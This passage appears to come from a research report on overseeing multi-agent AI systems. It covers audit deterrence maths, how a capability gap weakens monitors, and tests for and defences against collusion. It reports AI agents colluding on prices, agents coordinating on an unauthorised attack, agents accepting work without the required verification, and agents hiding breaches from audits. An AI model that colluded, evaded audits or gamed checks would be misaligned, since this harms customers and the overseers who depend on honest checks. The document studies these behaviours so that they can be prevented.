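More capable agents can also take more work to monitor. A penalty's deterrent effect depends on d, the chance that an audit recognises a real breach, and d tends to fall when the agent is more capable than the auditor. To keep meeting the deterrence condition p(d − e)F ≥ g, the operator then has to audit more often or raise the penalty.

Suppose each audit uses 2,000 tokens and wrongly blames a compliant agent 1% of the time, and an agent can lose at most 25 times what it gains from a breach. The table shows how many of a thousand agents the operator has to audit each round.

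| Breaches recognised in an audit | Audits needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 82 | 164,000 |
| 10% | 444 | 888,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 million |
| 4% | Not enough even if every agent is audited | – |

A wide gap in capability can therefore multiply the work per agent by twenty or make deterrence impossible. With more audits, the operator also punishes more innocent agents: about four per round at 444 audits per round, compared with one every two rounds at 45.

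*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to estimate how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and 9–14% in the other three. These are not audit rates, so they can't go straight into the table, but they show how much the success of oversight depends on the kind of task.

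*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the gap matters most for work that is easy to do and hard to verify. For example, it is hard to check that a long code change contains no hidden flaw, and a more capable agent may hide the flaw better. Rules about things that a simple program can count, such as a limit of 100 requests a minute, stay easy to enforce as agents improve.

Operators can also use more capable AI monitors, since what matters is the capability gap between agents and monitors rather than the agents' absolute level. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that such monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. More capability may also not be enough. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and detected no link between their capability and how far they fell short of the best possible result. The models did much better when the prompt told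 them what to compare, so better instructions may reduce some of the extra work that a capability gap creates.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automating AI research can increase both the need for oversight and people's capacity to provide it. The gap between the two widens if the need grows faster than the capacity.

### What a strong agent gains and loses

A stronger agent may also gain more from a breach. If two agents take the same extra computing time, the faster one gets more done with it. The stronger agent may also lose less from being excluded, because it can do for itself more of what the group used to do for it.

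Suppose an operator bars agents from a shared code library if they break a rule. A weak agent gains $0.50 from a breach and loses $10 of work if barred, so a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A strong agent gains $1 and loses only $2, because it can quickly write most of the missing code itself, so deterring it requires a 50% chance of detection.

This doesn't hold for every kind of exclusion. If the operator instead bars agents from a market, a strong agent may lose more than a weak one because it was earning more there and can't replace the customers. If its gain from a breach and its loss from exclusion are both ten times the weak agent's, the chance of detection needed to deter it is the same. An operator can achieve a similar effect by asking each agent for a deposit in proportion to what it could gain from a breach.

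### If the rules reward cooperation

It may not matter whether capable agents are selfish, as long as the rules reward cooperation. *CoopEval* supports this, since repetition, mediation and contracts led to almost full cooperation once users had switched to the models that earned most. So does the bonus that nearly tripled o3's output. It is also easier to design rules for a selfish agent that understands them than for one whose willingness to cooperate changes with each new version.

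But even with the bonus, which made sharing in its own interest, o3 reached only about half the optimum. A reward for cooperation doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate fully.

Cooperation that depends on a reward may also stop when the reward does. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Affonso ran, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth. In the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it, it never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. A deposit could keep players cooperating in the last round. Defecting gained a player at most 2 points in that game, so a selfish player would cooperate to the end if defecting meant losing a deposit worth more than that.

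Agents also have to accept the rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions almost every time, but o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time. Agents that can punish others won't necessarily use that power well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, though the punishment may not have caused the falls.

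Many shared resources have no such rules yet. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers that competed to collect training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally overloaded some of them. In their own simulations without sanctions or reputation, selfish instructions took over in large groups. Repeated dealings may not prevent this in an open market, since *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that cooperation based on repetition weakens when the players differ.

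Rules that reward cooperation also work only if someone can recognise a breach. If a capable agent can hide its breaches so well that an audit is no more likely to blame it than to blame an innocent agent, then d equals e in the deterrence condition, and no penalty will deter it.

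## When cooperation among agents harms others

Rules that reward cooperation among agents can leave everyone else worse off. In a price-fixing ring, sellers use messages to agree on a price, public records to see who broke the agreement, and a convention such as "match the listed price" to avoid discussing it again.

### A test for collusion

To tell whether an arrangement is collusion, meaning cooperation at the expense of outsiders, compare it with what would happen if each agent acted alone, and ask:

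- **Who gains** from it?
- **Who pays** for it, in money, delay or lost choice?
- **Who consented** to it, or to rules that allow it?

An arrangement is collusion if it harms someone outside the group who has not consented. A company that loses customers because two rivals' agents built a better product together is harmed, but this is not collusion because the company accepted the rules of the market when it entered.

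Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. The test here leaves out secrecy because the harm is the same whether or not the cooperation is secret. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also leaves it out.

A buyers' pool shows why consent matters. Suppose the agents of twenty small firms combine their orders into one, which cuts the supplier's delivery costs from $1,000 to $200. If the pool negotiates a $500 discount, the supplier is still $300 better off and no one is harmed. If it negotiates a $1,000 discount, the supplier is $200 worse off. A supplier with other customers could have refused, so its acceptance counts as consent. But if the pool includes nearly every buyer and its members have promised not to order separately, the supplier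 would lose almost all its customers by refusing, so its acceptance hardly counts as consent.

When agents agree not to overload a server, other users usually benefit too because they get faster service. But if ten agents divide all the server's capacity among themselves, an eleventh agent that had no say in the agreement can't use the server.

Sellers that match prices without talking are harder to judge. Customers who pay the listed price have not agreed to an arrangement that removes cheaper offers. Identical prices alone don't prove there is such an arrangement, because identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge the same price, close to cost. The test is how far the price is above the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language-model sellers could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller takes the whole market.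 The paper avoids the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. The price test likewise shows whether customers are harmed, not whether anyone broke the law.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't show whether there is a cartel that punishes price cuts or only an artefact that looks like one. Its audit runs copies of the same market, forces an agent to deviate, and checks how the others respond. Customers pay the high price in both cases, but preventing retaliation won't lower it if the agents keep prices high out of habit.

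### Anthropic's pricing game

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods at the same wholesale cost to each, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices through public listings.

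To see why sellers in such a ring keep their prices high, suppose customers buy 80 units per round from whoever is cheapest. If eight sellers all charge 20 for units that cost them 10, each sells 10 units and earns 100 per round. A seller that charges 19.99 sells all 80 units and earns about 799, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. It gains about 700 once and loses 100 in every later round, so undercutting doesn't pay if the sellers expect at least seven more rounds. With n sellers, they must expect about n − 1 more rounds, so the probability δ of another round must be at least 1 − 1/n.

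| Agents (n) | Least δ to hold a high price | Least δ to sustain the public goods game (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Large groups need much more patience to fix prices than to maintain a public good, because a seller that undercuts the others takes all their customers, while a free rider keeps only the unit it would have contributed.

Anthropic's account gives no price levels and doesn't separate small groups from large ones, so it doesn't show how much customers would have lost or whether eight agents colluded as easily as three. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers. Its agents sold similar products, ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and could not exchange messages. The table gives averages over ten runs for each group size.

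| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | not within 1,000 |

More capable agents might keep prices high in larger groups, but the decline after three sellers fits the theory. Some differences between two sellers also lowered the markup. When only one could see its rival's past prices, the markup fell from 22% to 7%. Pairing a language model with an older kind of pricing program that learns by trial and error reduced it to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely changed the markup, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

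### Testing groups as well as single agents

In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had coordinated on an unauthorised attack in July. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group of agents may lack its members' safety properties and have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone. Yet he found hardly any tests of groups in the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models.

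Testing agents separately can miss much of the risk they pose as a group. Suppose an agent working alone starts a breach once in a thousand runs but always joins one it sees another agent commit. Testing a hundred such agents separately, once each, would find no breach 90% of the time. In a connected group of a thousand, at least one agent would start a breach 63% of the time, and all the others would then join it.

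### Measures borrowed from human institutions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the defences people use against collusion into five kinds: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, auditing, market design and governance. It proposes a version of each for AI agents. The mapping is conceptual, but other researchers have tested some of these measures.

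**Sanctions.** In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. An AI agent could instead receive a lower score, lose access to a tool or sit out a number of rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a penalty with a warning in a market of two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the sellers averaged 0.57 without intervention. Warning them that the market was monitored lowered this to 0.24. Fining them damages that increased the longer they overcharged, deducted from their profits, lowered it to 0.08. Each condition had only seven runs. When the prompt mentioned that cutting prices usually increases sales, the sellers averaged below 0 even without intervention.

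Enforcement also worked better than a written ban in a test reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of sellers chose how much of several products to supply, in 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, and a ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Published rules with automatic sanctions and a permanent log reduced it to 5.6% of runs.

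Sanctions may work less well once collusion has formed. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could accept it only after seeing its complete log. The logs were too long for the channel, but accepting usually earned a reward, so the agents learned to accept work without seeing the complete logs. This would have harmed anyone who relied on the checks. A penalty for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect on any of the three models. Even after the agents were told that the rewards had stopped, both agents in a pair accepted in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. The study covered only 15 pairs per model.

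**Leniency.** A leniency programme waives the fine for the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Suppose each seller in a cartel expects to gain another 50 if nobody confesses, but still faces a 10% chance of a fine of 100. Staying silent is then worth 40 if nobody else confesses and −100 if somebody does, while confessing first is worth 0. A seller does better to confess if it thinks the chance that somebody else will is above 40/140, or about 29%. In a cartel of two, the other seller alone must be that likely to confess. In a cartel of eight, a 5% chance for each of the other seven is enough if they decide independently, since 1 − 0.95⁷ is about 30%.

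Leniency therefore becomes more effective as the ring grows, provided its members decide independently. Eight copies of one model may all make the same choice and report nothing. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might file false reports, and that an agent that came to charge high prices without a plan may not recognize that it has anything to report.

**Auditing.** Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages, actions and memory, and auditing at random as well as when suspicious patterns appear. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Colosseum* why auditors need both messages and actions. They gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the team's result with the best it could have achieved. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and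 then acted harmlessly, so an auditor who read only the messages would have blamed agents that did no damage. Because the private channel gave the pair both extra communication and secrecy, it is hard to tell which mattered.

Auditors may also need to see what owners tell their agents. Agrawal and colleagues ran auctions with five GPT-4.1 sellers and five buyers, where the competitive price was $90. An AI overseer that read the sellers' messages lowered the average trade price from $90.52 to $86.24. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, the price rose to about $96, with or without the overseer.

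**Market design.** Some measures make collusion harder. After container-shipping companies had signalled price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing prices they had not committed to. Sealed bids let a member of a bidding ring undercut the others before they can respond. New competitors also help. In Garra's market, adding a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level for two sellers brought the other two sellers' prices below the competitive level for three, though part of the drop came from the increase in competition.

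**Governance.** Idowu and colleagues suggest separating the people who run agents from those who oversee them, introducing agents in stages, and giving a person the power to freeze the system. They also recommend rotating agents among partners, but replacing only some members of a colluding group may not stop the collusion. When Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a fresh copy and left the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in half the runs with one model and in most or all runs with the other two.

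### Blame, copies and legitimate cooperation

When eight sellers each match the lowest listed price, there is no ringleader to punish. Under Garra's damages, each seller pays for its own overcharge, so the regulator doesn't have to establish who raised prices first. This requires the regulator to know the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the simulation's demand formula, but there may be no reliable estimate in a new market for AI services.

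An owner can also replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy. Idowu and colleagues ask how much a model has to change before it counts as a different agent. The question matters less if each agent's ID is tied to its owner.

Collusion is hard to tell from legitimate cooperation. Suppose 20 of a thousand cooperating groups on a platform are colluding, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the innocent ones. It flags 18 colluding groups and 49 innocent ones, so about 73% of the flagged groups are innocent. Agents that share training often act alike without any agreement, which could raise the error rate. If the platform punished every flagged group, agents would have a reason to avoid useful cooperation too.

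### What limits on communication cost

When sellers in the auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues could not message one another, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $87.71, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. But similar limits on messaging led agents to overuse the shared resource in the tests by Piatti and colleagues and to flood Anthropic's job queue.

Closing a channel between agents is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the value of the coordination it stops. Suppose a channel saves its users $1,000 a day, and collusion would cost customers $3,000 a day. If closing the channel lowers the chance of collusion from 60% to 10%, customers save an average of $1,500 a day, which is more than the users lose. If agents can still match prices through public listings and the chance falls only to 40%, customers save an average of $600 a day, which is less than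 the users lose. Hiding the listings would make matching harder, but buyers need them to compare prices.

Limiting what agents can discuss preserves more of the benefits of communication than banning messages altogether. For example, a platform could let competing sellers discuss server load, but not prices or customers, on a forum that customers and regulators can read. Idowu and colleagues point out that a complete ban could also stop an agent from reporting a collusion ring.

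In Cahyono's experiment, a limit on communication caused the collusion. Messages were limited to 200 characters, so agents that followed the rule had to reject all work, good or bad. Once Cahyono told colluding agents that they could send complete logs, they read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.
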